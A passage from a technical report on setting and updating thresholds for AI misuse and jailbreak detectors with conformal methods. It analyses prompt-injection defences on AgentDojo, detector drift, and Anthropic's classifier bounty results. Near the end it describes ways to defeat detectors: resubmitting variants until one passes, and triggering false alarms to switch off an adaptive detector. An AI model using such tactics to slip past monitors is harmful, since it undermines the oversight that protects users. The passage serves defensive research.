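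Both AgentDojo results rely on a score that no operator could use, because it measures how closely a field matches the text of the attacker's goal. The researchers used the same text to decide whether an attacker had altered the field. This score had an AUROC of 0.93, while a usable score, which compares a field's similarity to untrusted text with its similarity to the user's request, reached only 0.71. With the usable score and a 2% budget, the error rate for recipients was still at most 0.2% on every model, as expected, since the guarantee holds for any score.

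More surprisingly, the system interfered with about 16% of harmless fields whichever score it used. Almost no altered recipients got through, so the thresholds were evidently stricter than a 2% budget required. Tied scores are a plausible cause of this extra strictness.

The next table gives averages over the six models with the usable score. Two rows are simplified imitations of existing defences, PACT and CaMeL.

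| Method | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if the system rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal threshold | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed rule for each field, after PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Rule for whole calls, after CaMeL | 1.0% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 44.8% |
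| Conformal threshold for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Separate conformal thresholds stopped every attack, but the agent completed 9.9% of its tasks instead of 35.1%. The rule modelled on CaMeL let 1% of attacks through, and the agent completed more than twice as many tasks as it did with separate thresholds. Restoring a flagged field to a value from the user's request recovered much of the lost task completion. These completion rates come from replaying recorded runs, so they do not show how an agent would respond to a block, for instance by trying another route.

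The guarantee no longer holds when an operator keeps old thresholds for a new model or a new kind of attack. In eight such tests with a 2% budget, a single conformal threshold stayed within budget 57.5% of the time on average, while separate thresholds always did. Separate thresholds without the conformal correction did equally well, so the gain came from separating the thresholds. The correction mattered more when the researchers calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tools and tested on the fourth. Conformal thresholds for each role met the budget in all 24 combinations of model and tool set, while uncorrected ones met it in 19. The worst conformal error rate was 1.5%, but the system blocked or changed 42% of harmless fields.

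These budgets apply to individual fields rather than whole calls. A call with several sensitive fields has several chances of an error, and choosing the wrong tool does not count as an error. The calibration also counts fields from the same run as separate cases, which overstates the evidence, just as counting steps from the same task does.

### Groups that overlap

Each field in a tool call has one role, but a chatbot request can belong to several categories at once. For example, it can be in Portuguese, come from a business customer and concern chemistry. Calibrating every combination of ten yes-or-no features separately would require over 100,000 harmless cases, even if they were spread evenly, because there are 1,024 combinations and a 1% false alarm budget requires at least 99 cases in each.

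A simpler method calibrates each of the ten groups as a whole and gives a new request the most cautious threshold among the groups it belongs to, which for a false alarm budget is the highest one. If Portuguese requests have a threshold of 60 and business requests one of 55, a Portuguese business request gets 60. Raising a threshold never adds false alarms, so every group stays within budget. But many groups end up with far fewer false alarms than the budget allows, and the detector misses more harm than necessary.

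*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) avoids this waste by fitting all the groups together. The threshold for a request is a base value plus an adjustment for each group it belongs to. For a 1% false alarm budget, the fit minimises a penalty to which each harmless request adds 0.99 times its score's distance from the threshold if the score is above, and 0.01 times that distance if it is below. A slight increase in one group's adjustment reduces the penalty by 0.99 times the increase for each of the group's scores above the threshold, and adds 0.01 times the increase for each one below. At the minimum these changes balance, which requires 1% of the group's scores to lie above the threshold. The same argument applies to every group, however much the groups overlap. It does not apply to Portuguese business requests specifically unless the operator adds them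 as a group.

Jung and colleagues predicted incomes from US census data, with a 10% error budget and overlapping groups defined by race and sex. A single threshold produced too many errors in some groups and too few in others. The most cautious threshold made the predicted income ranges much wider than necessary for some groups. The joint fit kept the error rate very close to 10% in every group.

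The fit matches the calibration cases exactly, so with little data it is too optimistic about new ones. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, correct this by including the new case in the fit, much as the "+1" does in the rank rule. For misuse detection this is convenient, because the new request already has a score. The operator adds it to the harmless cases, refits, and flags the request if its score is above its own fitted threshold. The false alarm rate is then within budget in every named group, on average over calibration sets. If the scores vary continuously, it also falls below the budget by no more than

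G / ((n + 1) × p_g),

where G is the number of groups, n the number of calibration cases and p_g the group's share of cases. With ten groups and 10,000 harmless cases, the possible shortfall in a group that makes up 5% of traffic is two percentage points. That is more than a 1% budget, so the formula does not rule out a detector that never raises an alarm in that group. Reducing the shortfall to 0.2 points takes 100,000 cases. For a group of 5,000 cases that overlaps with no other, separate calibration would reduce it to 0.02 points.

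Jung and colleagues prove the stricter, high-probability guarantee, but halving its error takes roughly sixteen times as much data, compared with twice as much for the formula above. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the plain fit clearly exceeded its error budget when there were five to ten groups per 100 calibration cases, while their corrected version stayed close to the budget.

Aldirawi and Guo offer a compromise that keeps the guarantee without refitting for each request. The operator estimates the groups' adjustments on separate data, then calibrates a threshold for each group and applies the most cautious one. The error rate stays within budget even if the estimates are poor. If they are good, the groups' thresholds nearly coincide, so using the most cautious one makes little difference.

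#### Budgets that hold at each threshold

When the threshold varies from one request to the next, a group's overall error rate can also hide differences between requests with different thresholds. A group could have a 1% false alarm rate overall, but 0% for requests with a high threshold and 2% for those with a low one. Multivalid prediction requires the budget to hold at each value of the threshold within each group. Jung and colleagues achieve this approximately with a second procedure, which repeatedly finds the combination of group and threshold value that contributes most to the error and shifts the threshold for those cases, until the remaining discrepancies are small.

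In a simulation with 20 overlapping groups and 15,000 calibration cases, the procedure took about 46 rounds and left every group within about one percentage point of its target. That accuracy is good for the simulation's 10% budget but would be poor for a 1% budget. The theorem behind the procedure requires more than a billion billion cases for ten groups, even with a tolerance that permits errors of ten percentage points. An operator could not use this theorem to certify a threshold, though worst-case theorems can greatly overstate how much data a method needs in practice.

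### Groups that are unknown in advance

All these methods require the operator to name the groups. For operators who don't know which groups matter, Gibbs and colleagues suggest choosing a broad class of possible shifts in the mix of cases, such as every smooth change in the length and topic of requests. No method can guarantee the exact error rate for so large a class, but theirs estimates how far the rate departs from the budget under any particular shift. In simulations, the estimates closely matched the measured rates. Similarity weights, such as Schmitt's or those in Guan's *Localized Conformal Prediction* (2021), are a smooth form of grouping. Min and colleagues' error bound has one term for how much past cases differ from the new one and another for how few past cases there are.

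Sometimes an operator knows that a group exists but cannot tell who belongs to it. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) describes such a case in surgery, where a model confirms from video that a surgeon has reached a required safety checkpoint. The risky videos are those on which experts disagree, which nobody can know during the surgery. The calibration data includes labels from several experts, so the method can calibrate disputed and undisputed videos separately and then apply the more cautious threshold to all videos. An operator could do the same for dialects, using a calibration set in which speakers have stated their dialect, without having to guess any user's dialect. This raises the threshold for everyone, so the detector misses more harm.

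### Whether separate thresholds are fair

One objection to giving each user group its own threshold is that the detector can block one person's request and allow another's with the same score because the two people belong to different groups. This objection does not apply to separate thresholds for the fields of a tool call.

But requests with the same score can differ in content. In the earlier example with English and Amharic, a single threshold also treated the two groups differently, because it blocked harmless Amharic requests far more often than harmless English ones. Separate thresholds removed that gap but could let more harmful Amharic requests through, and some of the victims would probably be Amharic speakers.

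Experiments strengthen the objection. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gave people lists of possible answers from a model to help them decide. Lists calibrated to contain the right answer equally often for every group led to more unequal results than lists calibrated only on average. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when language models made the decisions. This is probably because groups with harder cases need longer lists to reach the same success rate, and longer lists help less. Lists of equal length across groups were associated with fairer results.

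These findings do not apply directly to a detector that blocks requests by itself, because it produces no lists. They would apply more closely where alarms go to human reviewers, who might get clear cases from one group and mostly doubtful ones from another. Even with automatic blocking, though, equalising one rate can worsen another outcome that matters more to the people affected.

The choice of error rate also matters because, as *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) points out, groups with equal overall error rates can have unequal rates among people with the same true outcome. A false alarm budget partly avoids this problem because it covers only harmless requests, but miss rates can still differ between groups.

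An operator can therefore measure both error rates for each user group without having to set thresholds by group. If a gap between groups comes from the detector's training, retraining may remove it without group thresholds. Retraining with a small share of dialect prompts nearly removed the gap for the image filter described earlier.

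## Thresholds that change as users and attacks change

Most of the thresholds described so far stay fixed until someone recalibrates them. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a fixed jailbreak detector goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The timing is partly simulated, because many of the dates reflect how popular a prompt was on a jailbreak-sharing website. The data also leave out attacks generated by software, so attacks may change faster today.

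Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the average miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as retraining with human labels for every prompt, because the attacks changed gradually and most new ones were similar enough to older ones for the detector to recognise. An entirely new kind of attack would defeat this method, since the detector would label it harmless and then be retrained on that wrong label. For such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, inserts other harmful requests into the jailbreak, and checks whether the model answers them.

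An operator can also change the threshold without changing the detector. The available methods depend on whether anyone finds out which decisions were wrong.

### Moving the threshold after every error

Adaptive conformal inference, one of the feedback methods in Schmitt's market tests, comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It replaces the fixed budget α in the threshold formula with a working level αₜ, which changes after each case:

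αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the threshold produced an error on case t and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. An error lowers the working level, which makes the next threshold more cautious. Each case without an error raises the working level slightly.

Suppose an operator has a 10% false alarm budget and uses a step size of 0.05. The calibration scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so a working level of 10% gives a threshold of 90. After the second harmless item, users start sending requests that score much higher.

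| Harmless item | Working level | Threshold | Score | False alarm | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0 | 40 | No | 10.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 89.5 | 72 | No | 11.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 89.0 | 93 | Yes | 6.5% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 93.5 | 96 | Yes | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 98.0 | 99 | Yes | −2.5% |
| 6 | −2.5% | None | 97 | No | −2.0% |

Once the working level falls below zero, the threshold is infinite, so the detector cannot raise an alarm. The level recovers by half a percentage point per harmless item, so the detector stays off for five harmless items, and any harmful request during that time gets through. With a 1% budget and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, three false alarms in a row would switch the detector off for 97 harmless items.

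With a miss budget, the same rule fails in the opposite direction. Three misses in a row would make the detector flag everything until it had caught 97 harmful items. At 0.1% prevalence, that would take about 97,000 requests.

#### Why the long-run average holds

Adding up the updates over T cases gives

number of errors = αT + (α₁ − α_T₊₁) / γ.

The working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each step is smaller than γ, and the level rises whenever it is below 0, where errors are impossible, and falls whenever it is above 1, where every case counts as an error. If the level starts at α, the number of errors after T items is at most αT + (α + γ)/γ. With a 1% budget and a step size of 0.005, the second term is 3, so 10,000 harmless items can produce at most 103 false alarms.

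This proof makes no assumption about the data, so the limit holds even if an adversary chooses every item. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the stream. Errors can therefore cluster after a change. If traffic becomes easier and 5,000 harmless items pass without a false alarm, the working level rises from 1% to 26%. A sudden change could then cause 53 false alarms in a row, and the false alarm rate since the start would still be 1.05%.

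A larger step size makes the threshold react faster to a change but swing more in stable periods. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size depends on how fast the correct level moves, which an operator doesn't know in advance. Some later variants therefore adjust the step size as they run.

Reviewed alarms supply enough labels to apply this method to false alarms, but controlling misses requires labels for harmful items that nobody flagged.

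### Paying for a few labels

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, consider a monitor that either handles a request itself or sends it to a more capable judge, such as a human reviewer. The monitor gets a label only for the requests it sends on, so it gets no feedback on its own decisions.

For each request, the monitor returns a set of possible labels. The set contains the most probable label and any other whose probability is within a margin m of it, so a larger margin gives a larger set. The method starts with a list of candidate margins and sends a small random share ε of requests to the judge. Each label from the judge shows how every margin on the list would have performed on that request. The method multiplies these results by 1/ε to account for the unlabeled requests. Because the judged requests are chosen at random, the resulting estimates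 are correct on average. The method then chooses the margins with the best record more often.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. They trained a small classifier on ordinary prompts, then gave it prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. Its top label was correct for 78.5% of the ordinary prompts but 59.1% of the rewritten ones. The method selected roughly 345 of 6,404 rewritten prompts (about 5.4%) for labelling.

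| | 8 candidate margins | 64 candidate margins |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts whose set contained the right label | 77.6% | 72.1% |
| Average number of labels in a set | 5.75 | 2.99 |

In the first row, every prompt sent for review counts as a failure. Among the prompts the monitor handled itself, the rates were about 82% and 76%. Adaptive conformal inference, which received the label of every prompt, achieved similar coverage with smaller sets, but Skalse and colleagues describe the gap as surprisingly small.

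These results don't directly give error rates for a detector that blocks requests. A set of three labels may include "safe" along with two kinds of risk, so the operator still has to decide whether to block. The guarantee is also much weaker than the measured coverage. In the test with 64 margins, the method's main setting was 75%, but the theorem guarantees expected coverage of only about 48% for a stream of this length. By the same formula, reducing that 27-point gap to one point would take about 131 million prompts and 258,000 labels. At 0.1% prevalence, only about 258 of those labels would be for harmful prompts.

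### Keeping some of the budget in reserve

Adaptive conformal inference can exceed its error budget for a while before it adjusts. In *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, Fang (2026) proves that no method can guarantee that single predictions stay within budget at every moment, unless it gives an answer that can't be wrong, such as an infinitely wide range. The method must predict before the outcome is known, and the data may change at exactly that point. An average error rate can stay within budget despite one such failure if enough of the budget is left.

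Fang starts from the same sum as in the proof above. After t cases, a budget of α allows αt errors, and adaptive conformal inference sets its working level by comparing this allowance with the errors so far. Fang's method subtracts a statistical margin and a fixed reserve from the allowance. The margin covers the possibility that the true error rate is higher than the observed one, and the reserve covers errors that could occur before the method reacts to a change. If the resulting level is zero or less, the method abstains. With 95% confidence, the true error rate, averaged from the start, then stays within budget at every moment.

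The method must build up this reserve before it can make predictions. By Fang's formulas, it abstains for about the first 310 cases with a 5% budget and the first 1,550 with a 1% budget. For a detector with a false alarm budget, abstaining means raising no alarms, so the operator would need people or another safeguard to cover that period.

Fang simulated 10,000 numerical forecasts with a 5% error budget and changed the data after 4,000 and 7,000 cases. The table gives the median, over 500 simulations, of the highest average error rate each method reached at any time.

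| Method | Average since the start | Average over the last 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error level | 7.9% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| Fang's method, controlling the average since the start | 3.9% | Not reported |
| Fang's method, controlling the last 500 cases | Not reported | 0.1% |

Feedback removed most of the damage from the changes. Fang's method kept the average error rate since the start within budget in every simulation, abstaining on 16% of the first 4,000 cases and about 3% of the rest. But the version in the last row abstained on 96% of cases. A 5% budget allows only 25 errors in 500 cases, and the statistical margin alone is larger than that.

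Some operators want to promise that no week will go over budget. Fang finds that, without assumptions about how traffic changes, a useful promise like this is possible only for a limited monitoring period. The average since the start is much easier to control, but after a year of good results, a disastrous week would barely change it.

### Controlling the worst outputs

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback to control the severity of errors, measured by conditional value-at-risk, also called expected shortfall. In the main test on toxic text, this is the average toxicity of the worst 15% of outputs, and the target is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

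An average of the worst cases is hard to update one output at a time, because a new output can change which ones belong to the worst 15%. Chen and colleagues solve this by also tracking a cutoff c, an estimate of where the worst 15% begins. Each output with toxicity R incurs a charge of

c + max(R − c, 0) / 0.15.

At the best choice of c, the average charge equals the average toxicity of the worst 15% of outputs. The method moves c towards its best value and adjusts the filter according to how far each charge is from the target. Suppose c is 0.05 and the step size is 0.05, as in the test. A harmless output has a charge of 0.05, which relaxes the filter's threshold by 0.0025. An output with a toxicity of 0.2 has a charge of 1.05, which tightens the threshold by 0.0475, or 19 times as much.

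In the test, a filter removed replies from the small model Llama 3.2 3B if a deliberately biased toxicity classifier scored them above the threshold. The original classifier stood in for human judgement. The method kept severity close to its target whether the mix of replies was stable, grew steadily more toxic or fluctuated sharply. A fixed threshold, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, kept severity well below the target in all three cases, so it was safe but stricter than necessary. The experiment therefore shows that feedback can make a filter less restrictive, but it does not show that feedback prevents a failure.

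The theorem holds even if an adversary sees the current threshold before choosing the next output. Its bound on how far the severity can exceed the target shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of outputs. With the constants in the proof, the severity could still exceed its target of 0.1 by more than 0.15 after 10,000 outputs. The method also needs a toxicity rating for every output that it lets through.

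### Drift alarms without labels

Without labels, an operator can still watch for changes in the scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest gap, at any score, between the percentages of reference scores and recent scores that fall below it. For example, if 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.2, the gap at 0.2 is 30 percentage points. Leong set the alarm level using 50 streams in which nothing changed.

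Leong ran 800 tests, combining four safety classifiers with five kinds of change. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. In 694 tests (86.8%), the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without the change. When the alarm used the latest 100 scores, it went off about 40 prompts after the change on average. All 106 failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream.

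These tests changed the traffic drastically, from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a separate simulation, Leong mixed a constant share of new prompts into ordinary traffic. That share had to reach 20% before the alarm detected it at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. But its reliability on varied traffic is unknown, because two runs of the same experiment gave false alarm rates of 6.6% and nearly 100%.

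Harmless variety in prompts also set off the drift alarm. When Leong replaced uniform test prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. As with Tehabsim's curated prompts, the calibration data had to resemble real traffic.

#### One change in scores, three possible causes

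A drift alarm cannot identify what has changed. The first column of the next table shows the detector from the start of this report, which raised 1,790 alarms on 100,000 requests. The other columns show three changes that would each increase the number of alarms to 2,580.

| | Before | More harm of the same kind | Harmless traffic changes | New attacks that the detector often misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
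| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct alarms | 800 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,620 |
| False alarms | 990 | 980 | 1,780 | 960 |
| Total alarms | 1,790 | 2,580 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Harmful requests missed | 200 | 400 | 200 | 2,380 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 45% | 62% | 31% | 63% |

Reviewing the alarms would identify the change in harmless traffic, because only 31% of the alarms would be correct. It would not distinguish an increase in the same kind of harm from attacks that the detector often misses, although the number of missed requests differs almost sixfold between these two cases. To tell them apart, someone has to label a sample of unflagged requests.

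Looking at every score instead of just the number of alarms does not solve the problem. If a share π of requests is harmful, the overall distribution of scores is

f = πh + (1 − π)g,

where h is the distribution for harmful requests and g the one for harmless requests. Without labels, the operator sees only f. A change in f can come from π, from h, from g or from a combination of them. The operator can rule out some explanations only by assuming that one or more of these stayed the same.

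Attacks that score like ordinary requests hardly change f at all, so no alarm based on scores will detect them.

### Why reweighting old cases failed

After a drift alarm, an operator might reweight old labelled cases by the density ratio, which is how common such prompts are now divided by how common they were before. Schmitt's formula is a guess at this ratio based on recency and market conditions, whereas Leong estimated it from the prompts themselves.

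Leong trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell new prompts from old ones. Its inputs were each safety classifier's embeddings, which represent a prompt as a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers. Each prompt's weight was the estimated odds that it was new, so a prompt with odds of three to one got a weight of 3. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers, all or nearly all of the 300 calibration cases ended up with the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights don't favor any cases over others, so the adaptation had almost no effect. The usual check, effective sample size, would not reveal this problem because it reaches its highest possible value, here 300 out of 300, when all weights are equal.

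This happened because the regression separated old prompts from new ones too well. When data has more dimensions than points, a flat boundary can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the groups are random. Leong's regressions had only a few hundred prompts to learn from. A regression that separates the groups perfectly treats every old prompt as something that never occurs in the new traffic, so all the old prompts get the minimum weight.

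Leong confirmed this for one of the classifiers by randomly splitting old prompts into two groups and labeling them "old" and "new". The regression sorted 94% of its training prompts correctly but did no better than chance on other prompts, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum even though the groups differed only randomly. The classifier that avoided the collapse also had 768 dimensions, so the number of dimensions is not the only factor.

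Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights helped the two largest classifiers. On published jailbreaks, the share of prompts whose true label was in the predicted set rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. With 128 dimensions, the share collapsed again for both. Leong did not measure how often the improved sets contained both "safe" and "unsafe", so some of the gain may come from sets that include both labels. Also, the old cases were all harmless and the new ones were all labelled harmful, and weights based on resemblance are not designed to correct for that change.

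### Recognising an attack of a new kind

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* uses a more specific alarm, designed to go off only when a series of attacks matches none of the known methods. Its detector, Persist-3, compares the target model's activations for each prompt with those for every known kind of attack. For each kind, it computes a p-value, which is roughly the share of that kind's calibration prompts that are at least as unusual for the kind as the new prompt.

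Persist-3 converts each p-value into −log p, which is larger when there is stronger evidence that a prompt does not belong to a known kind of attack. This value averages about 1 for prompts that do belong, and a p-value of 0.05 gives about 3. For each known kind, Persist-3 averages −log p over the last ten prompts, then takes the lowest of these averages. It raises an alarm only if this lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, which means that the recent prompts fit even the closest known attack poorly. A switch from one known attack to another should therefore not trigger an alarm, except perhaps briefly while the last ten prompts contain both.

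Tests on four small models used eleven kinds of attack, treating each in turn as the unknown one. Persist-3 detected the unknown attack in 45.8% of streams, and SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams of a single known attack. Both tend to miss attacks that closely resemble a known method, and across the eleven kinds, this resemblance predicted Persist-3's detection rate (correlation 0.98).

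An alarm can trigger stricter review of everything that follows in the stream. With MTK, the activation-based detector from Tehabsim's study, the share of successful jailbreaks intercepted rose from 39.7% to 47.1% under Persist-3 and to 49.7% under SR-DKW. These streams contained only attack prompts. In real traffic, an operator would first have to separate the attacks from a much larger number of harmless requests, for instance by following one suspicious account.

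### Attackers who react

An attacker who can see which prompts get through can defeat a fixed threshold by trying repeatedly. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and an attacker tries 20 variants with independent results, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. The attacker can then reuse that variant and share it with others, so the miss rate can approach 100% without any change in the detector. Similarly, users of the website that supplied much of Piet's data voted for the jailbreaks that succeeded, and the most popular ones appeared first.

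Recalibrating on the successful variants only restarts the process, because the next attacks will depend on the new threshold. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector, and the guarantee from Skalse and colleagues covers only an adversary who chooses the whole stream in advance.

The guarantees for adaptive conformal inference, Fang's method and the control of severe outputs hold even when an adversary reacts, but they require labels for the errors they control. The adversary can also determine how useful the detector is, because if attackers keep getting past a detector with a miss budget, its threshold drops until it flags nearly everyone.

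Attackers can exploit a false alarm budget by sending harmless requests that look harmful, such as questions about the history of chemical weapons. In the earlier example with a 1% budget, three false alarms in a row switch the detector off for the next 97 harmless items. After that, one false alarm per hundred harmless items is enough to keep it off almost all the time. The false alarm rate stays at about 1%, as guaranteed, while harmful requests get through. An operator can make the attack harder by counting at most one false alarm per account, although an attacker with many accounts could still carry it out.

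## What AI companies and online platforms disclose about detector errors

AI companies publish figures on their misuse detectors in research papers, blog posts and system cards (the reports that accompany new models). Few of these figures are strictly false alarm rates or miss rates. Many count everything a detector blocked, rightly or wrongly, and what counts as one alarm varies between documents. No leading AI company appears to have reported using conformal prediction or a similar certified method to set a detector's threshold.

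### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has described one family of detectors in detail, its Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to stop requests and replies that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects that a language model uses to write training examples.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first tested a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. They then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. To choose its thresholds, they tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations.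 They did not apply the rank rule's correction for sample size, so the true rates could be somewhat above the limits.

The table shows how the practical version performed. MMLU and GPQA are collections of exam questions, and GPQA's are at graduate level.

| Test material | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate |
| 1,000 WildChat queries about chemistry | Classifiers blocked another 3.4%, beyond the 3.6% that Claude itself refused |
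| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.5% false alarms |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26% false alarms |
| 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds not used in training | The guarded system refused over 95%, compared with 14% without classifiers |

The 0.38 points correspond to 19 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The 0.38 figure approximates a false alarm rate, because some of the 19 conversations may have been harmful and the figure excludes harmless requests that the classifiers flagged but Claude would have refused anyway.

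False alarm rates also varied widely by subject. The classifiers blocked chemistry queries about nine times as often as ordinary conversations, and graduate-level chemistry questions nearly 70 times as often. A chemist using Claude for work would therefore have met far more false alarms than average. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors while catching the same share of attacks.

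#### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long shadow deployment, in which a detector runs on live traffic without affecting users. They compare this with 0.38% in the first paper, and the comparison suggests that refusals fell by almost 90%.

But the first paper counted conversations and the second counted queries. If a conversation contains five queries and flags are independent, a rate of 0.05% per query becomes about 0.25% per conversation. The first paper's figure also covered only chemical weapons and excluded Claude's own refusals. The second paper provides a fairer baseline, a rebuilt version of the earlier design that refused 0.073% of queries. The final system refused about a third fewer queries than that version.

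To measure robustness, Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get past the classifiers. In the next table, a serious breach is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Production queries refused | Serious breaches | Test queries | Breaches per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
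| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The last column measures how often attackers found a method that worked on most of the questions, not the miss rate. It depends on the attackers' skill as well as on the classifiers. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these rates, and the counts are small. If the final system were no more robust than the rebuilt earlier one, it would still have done this well by chance about 15% of the time. The clearest gain was that the final system needed about an eighth of the computation of the two classifiers in sequence.

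The refusal rates are also hard to compare because the systems guarded different Claude models and ran in different periods. For the first three systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the blocking threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and all three refused a smaller share of production queries. This is the opposite of what Tehabsim and colleagues found with curated prompts, perhaps because WildChat contains real users' conversations.

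Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers, but they give no rate. They also don't break down production refusals by language or customer type, or estimate how many harmful production requests got through.

#### Detectors with two stages

In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. Fewer than 1% of those exchanges end in a refusal, so the 5.5% measures workload rather than errors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations on a sensitive subject, such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines them.

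A two-stage detector catches a harmful request only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful requests, the whole system can catch at most 95%, however good the second stage is. Outsiders therefore need the error rates of the complete system, because those of either stage alone can be misleading.

### Figures for newer models

Anthropic has since added a detector that prompts Claude to assess each conversation after it replies. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful. It flagged 94% of those with high priority for review.

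These figures state the unit, the false alarm rate and the detection rate together, which makes them more informative than most. But the 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both classifiers miss doesn't count as a miss. The same post reports that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so misses by one or both classifiers are a real concern. If the 1% also comes from comparison with the stronger classifier, some of the "false" positives may be harmful conversations that only self-assessment detected.

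Anthropic's announcements often give a reduction or a share of sessions instead of an error rate for detectors that intervene while a user is working. When Fable 5's biology classifier raises an alarm, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives "What is protein?" as an example of a query that triggered the filters.

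Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. By that estimate, fewer than 5% had at least one, and some of those fallbacks were presumably correct. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a retrained classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The announcement gives no starting rate, so the reduction could be from 4% of queries to 0.6%, or from 1% to 0.15%. It also doesn't say how many harmful queries the new classifier misses, only that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

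Anthropic's comparison of false alarms between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, mentioned earlier, also included no rates. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on tests someone built. An outsider who can't see the tests or the scores can't tell how large the improvement was.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a more informative estimate from Fable 5's original system card, in a passage that Anthropic later revised. Anthropic estimated that a safeguard limiting the model's help with developing frontier language models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. The estimate covers all interventions, including correct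 ones, but it shows why a company should report how concentrated its interventions are among organizations.

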